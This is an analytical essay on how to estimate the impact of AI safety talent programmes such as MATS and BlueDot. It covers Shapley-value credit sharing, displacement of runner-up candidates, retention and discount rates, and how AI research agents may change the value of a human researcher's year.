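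80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) cites the 60% as evidence that this work is effective. But like a placement rate, the figure does not show how many people the programmes added to the field. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours is more cautious about BlueDot Impact, which it says has nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles. For illustration, it assumes that BlueDot made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, for a total of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot's own estimate for its 2022 course, about one in six, would give about 160.

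The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that 61% considered it the most influential resource for their careers, while 7% chose CEA. 80,000 Hours had advertised the survey through its newsletter and podcast, and had emailed people who said it had helped them get a job. Even so, 59% of these respondents said that CEA had also influenced their career plans. A similar survey of CEA's contacts would presumably have favoured CEA.

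In broader surveys of the effective altruism movement, the share of respondents who said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved rose from 50.7% in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* to 58.0% in *EA Survey 2022*. In 2022, 44.0% also named personal contacts and 36.8% named groups. These three figures add up to 139% because people could choose several answers. They also measure influences on joining the movement, which is different from starting a career in AI safety. According to the Coefficient Giving essay, newcomers are now more likely to encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more arrived through effective altruism. The older rankings may therefore be a poor guide to what influences people today.

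### How the claims can exceed the total

Programmes can make honest claims about their impact that add up to more than they achieved together. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018) imagined a donor who gives $1,000 after contact with four charities, each of which spent $500 to reach such donors. Each charity reports that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey thought the same happened with talent. A new charity's founders, the organisation that supported them and their early donors could each say truthfully that the charity would not exist without them.

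A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that such cases are uncommon, because another supporter would often have stepped in if the first had not existed, and the founders might have done something else nearly as valuable. The commenter said that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change and usually assumed that it had only brought the change forward by six months to four years. Claims of that size are less likely to add up to more than the total impact, but the sum will still exceed it if another programme claims all the impact for itself.

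Suppose someone would do 2 researcher-years of work after taking only an introductory course, 4 after only a fellowship, 10 after both, and none after neither. If they do both, the course's counterfactual effect is 10 − 4 = 6 researcher-years, because they would have done 4 without it. The fellowship's effect is 10 − 2 = 8, because they would have done 2 without it. The two effects sum to 14 researcher-years, 4 more than the person actually does.

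Without the other, the course adds 2 researcher-years and the fellowship adds 4, for a total of 6. The other 4 researcher-years happen only if the person does both, perhaps because the course prepares them to get more out of the fellowship. Removing either programme would lose those 4 years, so they are counted in the effect of each.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each programme adds over every order in which the programmes could have joined. If the course comes first, it adds 2 researcher-years and the fellowship then adds 8. If the fellowship comes first, it adds 4 and the course then adds 6. The course's credit is (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4, and the fellowship's is (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6, for a total of 10. Each programme gets credit for what it would have achieved alone, plus half of the 4 researcher-years that need both.

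For n contributors, the credit of contributor i is:

credit of i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. s is the number of contributors in S, and v(S) is what that group would achieve without the others. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. If the person would have done some research without either programme, the evaluator has to subtract that amount first, since neither programme should get credit for it.

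Two extreme cases show how differently the methods can behave:

| Case | Course alone | Fellowship alone | Both | Counterfactual effects | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 and 8 (sum 14) | 4 and 6 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 10 (sum 20) | 5 and 5 |
| Either sufficient | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 (sum 0) | 5 and 5 |

Marius Hobbhahn's account of founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, resembles the case where both influences are needed. He says Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS, where he developed its research agenda and found its first staff. He also says philanthropists supplied its starting capital. If Apollo needed both, MATS and the philanthropists can each claim full credit for its existence.

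The opposite case may be common among people who apply to many programmes and would succeed after any one of them. If such a person attends two, neither has a counterfactual effect, because the other would have been enough. An evaluator who studied the programmes one at a time might recommend closing both, and the field would then lose all 10 researcher-years.

Each programme's Shapley credit is 5 in both extreme cases, so the credit alone doesn't show whether cancelling one programme would lose everything, as in the first case, or nothing, as in the second.

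### The case for sharing credit

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people who work on shared projects should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. His case rests on four properties that together fix the formula:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors in equivalent positions get equal shares.
- The credit for two results together is the sum of the credits for each.
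- Anyone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.

(He suggests that the fourth property can be derived from the other three. It can't, because splitting every result equally among all contributors, including useless ones, satisfies the first three.)

Sempere also valued that credit does not depend on who acted first. Because a fellowship usually comes late in the route to a job, an evaluator might treat the course as background and credit the fellowship with everything that happened afterwards. In the example, this would give the course 2 and the fellowship 8. If the same person had done the fellowship first, the course would get 6 and the fellowship 4. When credit depends on order, a funder could wait until others had paid for the early stages and then claim most of the result.

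His strongest argument concerns coordination. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R need one donation each and produce 10 units each. Each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 from P but only 10 from Q or R. If both maximize counterfactual impact, they fund P and produce 15 units, when funding Q and R would have produced 20. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for P and 10 for Q or R, which leads them to fund Q and R.

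### The case for counterfactual effects

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the method that Sempere rejected. If three organisations are each necessary for a benefit, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole benefit, and the mistake is to add the three figures together. An evaluator finds one organisation's impact by imagining a world without it in which the others still exist, but finds their collective impact by imagining a world without any of them. These are different comparisons, so there is no reason to expect the individual impacts to sum to the collective impact.

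The essay's author added in the comments that a donor who cares about counterfactual impact has a reason to coordinate. If the first donor persuades the second to abandon P, they produce 20 units instead of 15, so the persuasion has a counterfactual impact of 5.

The example changes if the donors can no longer coordinate. Suppose the second donor has irrevocably given $1,000 to P. The first donor can either complete P, for a total of 15 units, or fund Q, which leaves P to fail and gives a total of 10. The first donor's Shapley value is still 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so a donor who maximised Shapley value would choose Q and leave the world 5 units worse off.

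Maximising Shapley value can also lead funders to pay for duplicates. Suppose again that either programme is sufficient, and that a different funder pays for each. The second funder could instead spend the same money on an unrelated project worth 4 researcher-years. Switching would raise the total from 10 to 14 but lower that funder's Shapley credit from 5 to 4. This is a counterexample to Sempere's claim, which he supported with an informal proof, that people who each maximise Shapley value per dollar will maximise total value per dollar.

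Another commenter on the essay, who had proposed the two-donor example, conceded that Shapley values could fail badly in some cases. He mainly argued that people often forget to ask what all the participants could have done with their money instead. Neither formula accounts for those alternatives unless someone includes them in the calculation.

### Which number a funder needs

When other funders' plans are settled, a funder deciding on one grant needs the counterfactual effect. In the original example, a funder who already expects the course to run should value the fellowship at 8 researcher-years, because that much research would be lost without it. Using the Shapley credit of 6 instead could lead them to reject a fellowship that is worth its cost.

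The funder must still allow for how others would react. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a charity that puts $1 million into a project when a government department would otherwise have put in $500,000. The charity's impact is the extra $500,000 for the project, plus whatever good the department does with the money it saves. A small donor to a well-known fellowship may be in the same position if Coefficient Giving would have covered the shortfall.

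A funder that pays for several stages of the pipeline should compare their joint effect with their joint cost. A commenter on Joey's essay imagined one charity spending $6 on research and another spending $6 on publicising it. Together they raise $10, and neither can raise anything without the other. If the research will happen anyway, spending $6 on publicity is worthwhile because it brings in $10. If the research depends on the publicity, or if one donor has to pay for both, $12 brings in only $10 and the donor should fund neither.

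Coefficient Giving often funds several programmes that may influence the same person. Its capacity-building team supports university groups, BlueDot, MATS and 80,000 Hours. In the original example, a donor who funds both programmes has bought 10 researcher-years. Adding the two counterfactual effects would give 14 and make the combined cost per researcher-year look almost 30% lower than it is.

Shapley values are more useful for dividing a result that has already happened. Several funders might use them to publish figures that add up to the true total, or to agree on a fair way to split the cost of a shared pipeline. It helps in these cases that Shapley values don't depend on the order in which funders contribute, because this removes the incentive to be the last to pay. Estimating what happens to research if one funder withdraws requires a separate calculation.

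### Who counts as a contributor

Shapley credit depends on how finely the evaluator divides the contributors. Suppose the fellowship in the example consists of a mentor and an organisation, and neither achieves anything without the other. Treating them as separate contributors gives the course, the mentor and the organisation 3⅓ researcher-years each. The course's credit falls from 4 to 3⅓ and the fellowship's combined credit rises from 6 to 6⅔, although the career and the course's counterfactual effect of 6 researcher-years are unchanged.

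The researcher is a contributor too, since there would be no career without them. Counting the researcher alongside the two programmes cuts the course's credit from 4 to 2⅓ and the fellowship's from 6 to 3⅓, and gives the researcher the remaining 4⅓. A programme that shares credit with its participants will therefore look much less cost-effective than one that doesn't, even if they achieve the same results.

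Sempere acknowledged that Shapley credit depends on how contributors are counted. In one of his examples, an NGO sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one contributor, the NGO gets credit for 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the NGO gets credit for about 45,000. Funders comparing Shapley credits would first have to agree on a list of contributors, and programmes would have a stake in how that list was drawn up.

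### What an evaluator would have to find out

The larger obstacle is getting the information that the Shapley value requires. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, agree that the Shapley value can in principle handle cases where several contributions work only in combination. But to calculate it, an evaluator must know what every possible combination of contributors would have produced, and they argue that charity evaluators rarely know this.

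Two programmes have four possible combinations: neither, the course alone, the fellowship alone, and both. An evaluator can observe only the combination that happened. Four influences have 16 combinations, and the seven on Kidd's list have 128. Estimating one programme's counterfactual effect is easier because it requires only one unobserved outcome, the career without that programme.

Côté and Steuwer also warn against predicting the effect of the next contribution from the effect of the last one. They describe two farmers who can move a heavy rock together but not separately. Anyone who saw the first farmer push alone would conclude that farmers are useless for moving rocks. Similarly, a funder might test an introductory course in a country with no fellowships or jobs to follow it, see no effect, and stop, even though the course and a fellowship together would have produced many researchers.

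A study of near-miss applicants could supply some of the missing outcomes. A fellowship could compare the borderline applicants it accepted with those it rejected, separately for people who had taken a course and people who had not. This could show whether the fellowship helps one group more, as in the example, where it adds 8 researcher-years for someone who has taken the course and 4 for someone who has not. But people choose whether to take a course, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and splitting the sample would make an already small study even less precise.

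Surveys could cover more combinations at less cost. In the comments on Joey's essay, someone from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recalled asking organisations how much credit they deserved for a change in policy. They gave answers like 40%, but what this meant was unclear. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better. A programme could similarly ask its alumni when they would have started work in AI safety without the course, without the fellowship, and without either. The third answer would suggest whether the two programmes replace or reinforce each other, which a list of top influences can't show.

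## Whether someone else would have filled the post

Bringing someone new into the field adds no research if they displace an equally good candidate, so the general formula includes the share of posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published anything about displacement.

Suppose 100 alumni get jobs in AI safety, and 60 of them would not have entered the field otherwise. If 30% of those 60 posts had an equally good runner-up, 18 alumni displaced someone and the programme added 42 researchers. If the 18 runners-up would each have done only 80% as much useful research as the alumni who beat them, those alumni add the equivalent of another 3.6 researchers, and the total rises to 45.6.

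### What the runner-up does next

The figure of 42 assumes that every displaced runner-up is lost to the field. Some will take another safety job instead, and may displace a third person by doing so. Others will start a project of their own. The number of researchers that each new entrant adds, g, is then:

g = (1 − d) + d × (s + f × g), which gives g = (1 − d + d × s) ÷ (1 − d × f)

Here d is the chance that a post has an equally good runner-up, f is the chance that the runner-up takes another safety post, and s is the chance that they start something that would not otherwise exist. The remaining runners-up leave. The formula assumes that d is the same for every post along the chain.

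The table shows the result for the 60 new entrants, with invented values of 50% for f and 10% for s.

| Posts with an equal runner-up | Researchers added if all runners-up leave | Researchers added if half find another post and a tenth start something |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 52 |
| 60% | 24 | 39 |
| 90% | 6 | 21 |
| 100% | 0 | 12 |

When every post has an equal runner-up, the number of jobs fixes the number of employed researchers, and only new projects add to it.

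There is little evidence about what runners-up do. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. Five had begun building something independently, three were considering it, and seven felt that carrying on was no longer sustainable. They were mostly looking for non-research jobs, so their choices may be a poor guide to what a 24-year-old engineer would do. An evaluator should also be wary of counting a runner-up who goes independent as a full researcher. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) called independent research a "band-aid", because many people work better in a team and grants for working alone were hard to get.

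At the large AI companies, the person displaced may already work there. These companies fill jobs adding safety measures to their products mainly with their existing engineers, according to interviews by MATS Research. If an alumnus takes such a job, the engineer who would have moved into it stays on other work, which may include making models more capable.

### Whether people or posts are scarce

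In spring 2026 Weronika Żurek, who works on building the field, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in AI safety. She estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships that year. She thought the field had a strong supply of junior researchers, but too few senior ones to supervise them, and too few experienced operations staff, programme builders and grantmakers. She had been in the field for only four months, and warned that much of her material came from a handful of organisations, including MATS and Coefficient Giving.

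Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security jobs advertised on 80,000 Hours' job board over the three years to March 2026, or about 1,200 a year. There are roughly two fellowship graduates for every advertised job. The comparison is crude, since some fellows are still students or attend several fellowships, one advertisement can lead to several hires, and many jobs never reach the board. But most of the advertised jobs are not meant for recent fellowship graduates. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found few early-career posts among 69 open roles. Only 11 stated a minimum level of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

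The shortage of supervisors helps explain why organisations don't create more junior posts. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that even organisations with the money could not take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. These organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but had reached internal limits on headcount.

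In either situation, another good junior candidate affects who gets a post but not how many posts there are. A programme that produces a supervisor can increase the number of posts. If the supervisor can take on three juniors who would otherwise have found no place, the field gains four researchers from one placement, and the factor for unfilled posts is 4 rather than below 1.

Employers' accounts of their needs are consistent with this. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, listed the people that leading organisations found hardest to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. Junior researchers were not on the list. Kairos reported that research postings attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings often attracted between zero and five qualified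 applicants out of hundreds. It was launching a residency for non-researchers at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Clay (2025), in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, also described a broad consensus that research was not the most neglected career in the field.

Some technical specialists have been scarce for years. When Justen, Base and Li surveyed 19 AI safety experts in 2023, respondents wanted more information security experts above all. In 2026, Żurek still found few programmes training such people.

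Leaders at a summit on existential risk in February 2026 broadly agreed that talent was the main constraint on AI safety. This is consistent with the evidence of a crowded junior market, because "talent" includes founders and senior managers. So it would be a mistake to infer from this that displacement is zero for a fellowship whose alumni are mostly junior researchers.

### What hundreds of applicants per job can show

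One employer interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that a single special-projects job drew 670 applications. *From job posting to hire* describes a hiring round with 424 applications and three hires, or about 140 applications per hire.

These ratios are fairly normal, so they don't prove that posts are scarce. Gem's *Talent Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 165 million applicants across many industries, found that 0.2% of engineering applicants and 0.5% of all applicants get the job. Yet Gem, which sells recruiting software, describes technical jobs as the hardest to fill.

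The number of applications per job overstates the number of candidates per job because people apply for many jobs at once. If 500 people each apply for 20 of the same 100 jobs, every job receives 100 applications, although there are only five candidates per job. Fellowship acceptance rates are even less informative about whether someone else would have filled a post. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, but this shows how many people want training rather than how many could do an open job.

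Displacement depends on the gap between the person hired and the next best candidate, and employers disagree about how large that gap is. One told the interviewers that at least 20 applicants per round looked ready to advance. Another had found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Abraham Rowe, who had helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations, reported in *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (2025) that each role drew hundreds or thousands of candidates, but employers were often still unhappy with the choice.

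Nobody has measured the share of posts where the runner-up would have been as good as the person hired. On this evidence, 30% is probably too low for junior research posts and may well be too high for a chief of staff.

### Asking employers instead of alumni

Alumni rarely know who came second for their job, so the evidence has to come from employers. Thomas-Walters suggests collecting data on how long vacancies last, how often employers re-advertise them, how many people apply per hire in each type of role, and why searches fail. She would also ask hiring managers, when they make a hire, what they would have done if that candidate had not applied and who the other finalists were.

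A job can stay open for a long time for reasons other than a lack of candidates. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Candidates also reported that some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. If an employer interviews people and makes no offer, that is better evidence of scarcity than a slow search, though it can also reflect excessive caution.

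The value of a placement also depends on how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If it would have stayed empty for six more months and then gone to an equally good person, an alumnus who stays for four years adds only half a year of research in that post. Hiring managers should therefore say when they would otherwise have filled the post, as well as who they would have hired.

Asking managers at the point of hire has its own bias, since they have a motive to believe that the runner-up was much worse than the person they just chose. Evaluators could reduce this bias by collecting scores for all the finalists before the employer makes an offer. They could also study cases where the first choice turns the job down. The employer then has to hire the runner-up, search again or leave the post empty, so evaluators can observe what happens without the preferred candidate instead of asking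 someone to imagine it. People who turn down offers may be unusually strong, which would make the gap between them and the next-best option larger than average.

80,000 Hours (2025) comes closest to using employer-side evidence. Its headhunting service sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates. 80,000 Hours started the service in 2018, paused it in January 2021, partly because early data suggested it was less cost-effective than career advice, and restarted it in 2023. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had completed 491 searches and knew of 24 placements it had some effect on, or about one for every 20 searches.

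In 2025 the service counted 15 cases in which someone took a role that otherwise probably would not have been filled. The evidence was that the employer had hired a person "they weren't otherwise exploring", who had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person, but weaker evidence that the post would have stayed empty, because the employer might have chosen one of its own applicants.

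Later figures suggest that employers often find someone else. The service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. But De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that about half the people hired for the roles the service searched for had never been in its database of over 16,000 candidates. Those employers filled their posts by other means, though not necessarily with people as good as the service might have found.

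80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports similar survey results for its job board. Among 45 employers with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. Without the board, those employers would still have had roughly four fifths of their top candidates, assuming the candidates from other sources would have applied anyway.

Headhunting can also create a vacancy elsewhere. In *Is headhunting within EA appropriate*, the chief economist of IDinsight, a global development nonprofit, complained that several organisations had tried to recruit its key staff. If a headhunter moves someone between two equally useful organisations, the new employer will truthfully report that it would never have found this person, but the old one now has a post to fill, so an evaluator would have to ask both.

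### If every post would have been filled anyway

Defenders of talent programmes reply that the programmes also help employers screen candidates and hire faster, and produce founders who create new posts. These benefits can remain even if every participant who is hired takes a post that someone else would have filled. Research done during a fellowship also remains, because the programme creates the fellow's place.

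Programmes save employers little screening time. The employer with 424 applicants spent about 160 hours on the round, including 100 hours reviewing candidates for its three hires. If a programme's selection made all of that reviewing unnecessary, it would save about 33 hours per hire. For 100 placements, that is 3,300 hours, or 1.7 years of work. Programmes also take up applicants' time. If each of SPAR's 6,000 applicants spent only one hour on the form, that would be 6,000 hours, or three years of work.

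Screening is worth more if it leads to better hires. MATS Research's interviewees gave most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague, and fellowships provide both. An employer that would otherwise have left a post empty might fill it because of a mentor's reference. In that case, the post had no acceptable runner-up, so displacement was not total. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. If screening were a fellowship's main benefit, a funder should probably pay for those trials instead.

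Faster hiring could be worth more. The formula's speed-up term falls to zero under total displacement, because getting alumni ready sooner adds nothing if someone else would have been doing the job in the meantime. Filling posts sooner still adds research time, at 8.3 researcher-years for each month saved on 100 posts. A fellowship can save that time only if employers let its alumni skip part of the hiring process, or if it produces candidates before employers would have found others.

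Founders may be the most valuable alumni. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 100 alumni start two organisations that would not otherwise exist, each with six research posts that last four years. That makes 48 researcher-years, compared with 240 if the 60 new entrants had each worked for four years and displaced nobody. New posts are most valuable when displacement is high, because many good runners-up are available to fill them. When people are scarce, a new organisation has to recruit from existing ones. It may also draw on the same funders and senior researchers, and an evaluator should subtract any posts that other organisations can no longer support as a result.

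## From a changed career to years of research

In the general formula's example, each researcher added by the invented fellowship stays for four years. Funders can estimate this number from how much less they value later research and how many people leave the field each year.

The simplest method assumes that the same share of people stay each year. If 90% do, someone who starts now works the first year, has a 90% chance of working the second, an 81% chance of working the third, and so on. These chances add up to 10 years. A research discount rate then reduces the value of each year according to how far off it is:

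expected years = 1 ÷ [1 − retention × (1 − discount rate)]

With 90% retention and a 20% discount rate, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 3.6 years. With a 30% discount rate, it is 2.7 years.

| Share who stay each year | No discount | 20% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 years | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 95% | 20 years | 4.2 years | 3.0 years |

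Retention matters much less to a funder who discounts future researcher-years. Raising retention from 80% to 95% quadruples the undiscounted total, but increases the total by only 50% at a 20% discount rate.

The 90% annual retention rate is an assumption, though a plausible one. MATS says its 80% placement rate covers alumni who graduated before 2025. If all of them had entered the field straight away, and two years had passed on average, 90% retention would leave 81% of them in it. But some probably never entered, and if only 85% did, about 97% would have to stay each year to give the 80% rate. People who enter the field only because of a programme may also leave sooner than its other alumni, since they were less committed to begin with.

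Many people need more training before they can do useful research. A two-year delay reduces the 3.6 years to 2.3 at a 20% discount rate, and the 2.7 years to 1.3 at 30%. If a tenth of those remaining also give up each year, the totals fall to 1.9 and 1.1. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, its author said that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. She thought short timelines were a serious objection mainly to programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students.

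### Adding a researcher or speeding one up

If a fellowship lets someone start six months earlier without changing when they leave, it adds half a year of research. That half-year comes immediately, so discounting barely affects it. Without a discount, one added researcher is worth as much as 20 of these speed-ups. At a 20% discount rate, one added researcher is worth about seven, and at 30%, five or six.

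If the person would have worked for the same number of years whenever they started, the fellowship adds no research. It only shifts the whole career six months earlier, which is worth about 0.4 of a year at a 20% discount rate.

Many people fall between the two categories. Someone who would have stayed out this year might have entered five years later. Suppose that without the programme they would have had a 10% chance of entering in each later year, and that their leaving date would have been the same. The programme then adds 5.3 years instead of 10, or 2.8 instead of 3.6 with a 20% annual discount. Evaluators who count such a person as a whole added career will overstate the benefit, though discounting makes the error smaller.

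MATS aims mainly for speed-up, and has advertised that it "accelerated 446 fellows". Kidd has said it emphasises "acceleration over conversion" because he thinks it takes a long time to produce a researcher, many people drop out along the way, and newcomers often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors.

If speed-up is the main effect, how long alumni stay in the field hardly matters, because they would have had most of that career anyway. The multiplier argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also weakens, because in its simplest form it credits the recruiter with each new person's whole career. Someone who gives up a year of their own research to speed up others by six months each has to reach more than two people to come out ahead.

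Even when a programme mostly helps people enter the field sooner, much of its value can come from the few who would not have entered without it. Suppose 90 of 120 fellows enter the field. If all 90 would have entered six months later without the programme, it adds 45 researcher-years. If 15 of them would instead have stayed out, those 15 contribute 54 researcher-years, discounted at a 20% rate, and the other 75 contribute 37.5. In this example, people who would have stayed out account for more than half the value whenever they are more than about one in eight of those who enter. A programme like MATS therefore still needs a good estimate of its uplift.

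People can sometimes estimate how much sooner they started because of some influence, but the estimate may cover only part of the effect. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who thought about AI safety had made her take it seriously about six months sooner, which then led her to a summer fellowship. In the MATS alumni survey, a founder of the research organisation Timaeus thought that a research agenda like theirs would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Starting an agenda earlier can affect everyone who works on it, and the founder's own start date would not capture that effect.

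### Whether research is worth more now or later

The Center for AI Safety based its 20% discount rate on how research topics in machine learning grow. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* argues that a new topic often grows exponentially at first. When a field has three researchers rather than 300, good research is less likely to duplicate what others would have done, and those first few researchers can influence everyone who follows. The modellers guessed that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, would have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had emerged a year earlier. They considered even a 30% rate plausible, and thought an earlier arrival of powerful AI would be a further reason for a high rate.

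This argument ties the discount rate to growth in the number of researchers, so the rate should fall as that growth slows. If the value of another researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on a topic, a 20% discount corresponds to growth of 25% a year, and a 30% discount to growth of about 43%. Kidd estimates that the whole field of AI safety has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time people, so the comparison with three researchers now fits a new topic within the field better than the whole field.

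The modellers acknowledged the opposing view that the most valuable safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only become available later. They replied that the language models of 2023 already showed some deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks would stay useful even if AI systems were built differently. But they agreed that research on deception and power-seeking would become more relevant once AI agents were established. Agents are now widely used, so this argument for waiting is weaker than it was in 2023.

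Funders may also need different rates for different work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if powerful AI arrives soon. Building up AI safety research in China looks more valuable if powerful AI arrives later, partly because building up the field there will probably take a long time.

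To show how much the choice of discount rate matters, the Center's modellers considered research eight years away, when a student halfway through a first degree might finish a PhD. With a 20% discount, one year of research today is worth about 6 years of research then (1 ÷ 0.8⁸). For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year then (1 ÷ 1.2⁸), which is lower by a factor of about 26.

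A disagreement that large can change whether student or professional programmes rank higher. Suppose a professional programme produces one year of research now, and a student programme with the same budget produces three years of research eight years from now. With a 20% annual discount, the student programme is worth half as much as the professional one, while on the opposing view it is worth 13 times as much. The two are equally good at an annual discount rate of about 13%.

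Some of the Center's results are close enough for the discount rate to matter. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest for professionals, scored 390 QARYs per $1 million, and the undergraduate stipends scored 340. A slightly lower discount rate would probably put the stipends ahead, because most of their research comes later. The ranking of the NeurIPS social event is much less sensitive to the rate. Without discounting and the other late adjustments, the event would score about 400,000, compared with 18,000 for the stipends.

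The discount rate can also change how the student programmes rank. The student group, which includes PhD students, ranks first of the four at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones.

### The camp's results in research years

Holton first estimated that AI Safety Camp produced 333 QARYs per $1 million, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do 10 discounted years of work. But 90% retention gives 10 years before any discount. A 20% discount reduces this to 3.6 years, which lowers the estimate to about 120 QARYs per $1 million. A two-year delay before people start lowers it further, to about 76.

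Holton's revised figure of 4.5 years is still higher than 3.6 because it assumes that everyone works for exactly ten years. If a tenth of people leave each year, the average career is also ten years, but some of that average comes from people who stay for decades, and their later years count for very little after discounting.

The 120 leaves out the Center's weights for role, ability and topic, so it is less comparable to the Center's 140 for the student group than it looks. It also depends on an uncertain cost per new researcher. At $12,000, the lower end of the range in the camp assessment's summary, the result would be about 300.

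These figures exclude the researchers' salaries. The camp's evaluators estimated that a nonprofit grant to support an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At that rate, ten years of work costs $800,000, and the $30,000 spent producing the researcher is less than 4% of the total. The evaluators pointed out that if a company or government pays the salary, the original funder gets the later research for free. If the same funder pays for both, most of its money goes to salaries, and it should compare the new researcher's work with what an established one could do for the same amount.

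### How AI research agents change the value of a human year

These estimates assume that AI does not change how much a person can contribute. AI agents that do research could make a junior researcher's year worth much less, because the agents can do the same work, or much more, because each person can direct many agents.

There is now good evidence that AI can take over part of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran each experiment. On average, the best expert used 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match the expert's results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' scores on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by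 Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a recent fellowship graduate would probably have done worse.

Organisations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected this to reduce their need for junior people for technical work within two to five years. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay guessed in 2026 that about half of those who started in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability. The commenter would already give less priority to the early stages of the talent pipeline.

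The argument that AI will make human researchers more valuable depends on what the models still do badly. *TasteVal* gave participants their problems, so it did not test whether a model could choose a worthwhile one. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented method in 540 of the models' final submissions, though they found none in the human experts' submissions either. When they hid how four of the tasks would be scored, the two models they tested were about half as efficient, but with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

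Models seem to be weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

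If people keep this advantage, each can direct more research as the agents improve. But talent programmes may not produce the people who benefit most. MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and create work that someone has to redo. Another reader replied to the commenter that AI can also fill gaps in newcomers' knowledge, so they don't need five years of research experience to contribute. The commenter agreed about the five years, but expected AI agents to soon manage other agents as well as someone who knew little about AI safety could.

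Each view implies a different number of years per added researcher. If AI makes a person's work 25% more valuable each year, the increase exactly cancels a 20% discount, and the total returns from 3.6 years to 10. If AI makes the work 30% less valuable each year, the total falls to 2 years.

Human research might also stop mattering altogether once AI is good enough. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for AI that far exceeds human abilities moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They described this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If human research stopped mattering in two years, someone who needed two years of training first would contribute nothing. In that case, an added researcher who could start today would contribute 1.9 years at 90% retention, about as much as four six-month speed-ups.

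## Weighting researchers by quality

The last factor in the general formula is the quality weight. A weight of 20 means that one hour of a person's research is worth 20 hours of a reference researcher's. A funder who accepts this weight should be willing to pay 20 times as much for that person's hour, and should prefer losing 19 reference researchers to losing that one person. Someone willing to enter 20 in a spreadsheet might hesitate to make that choice.

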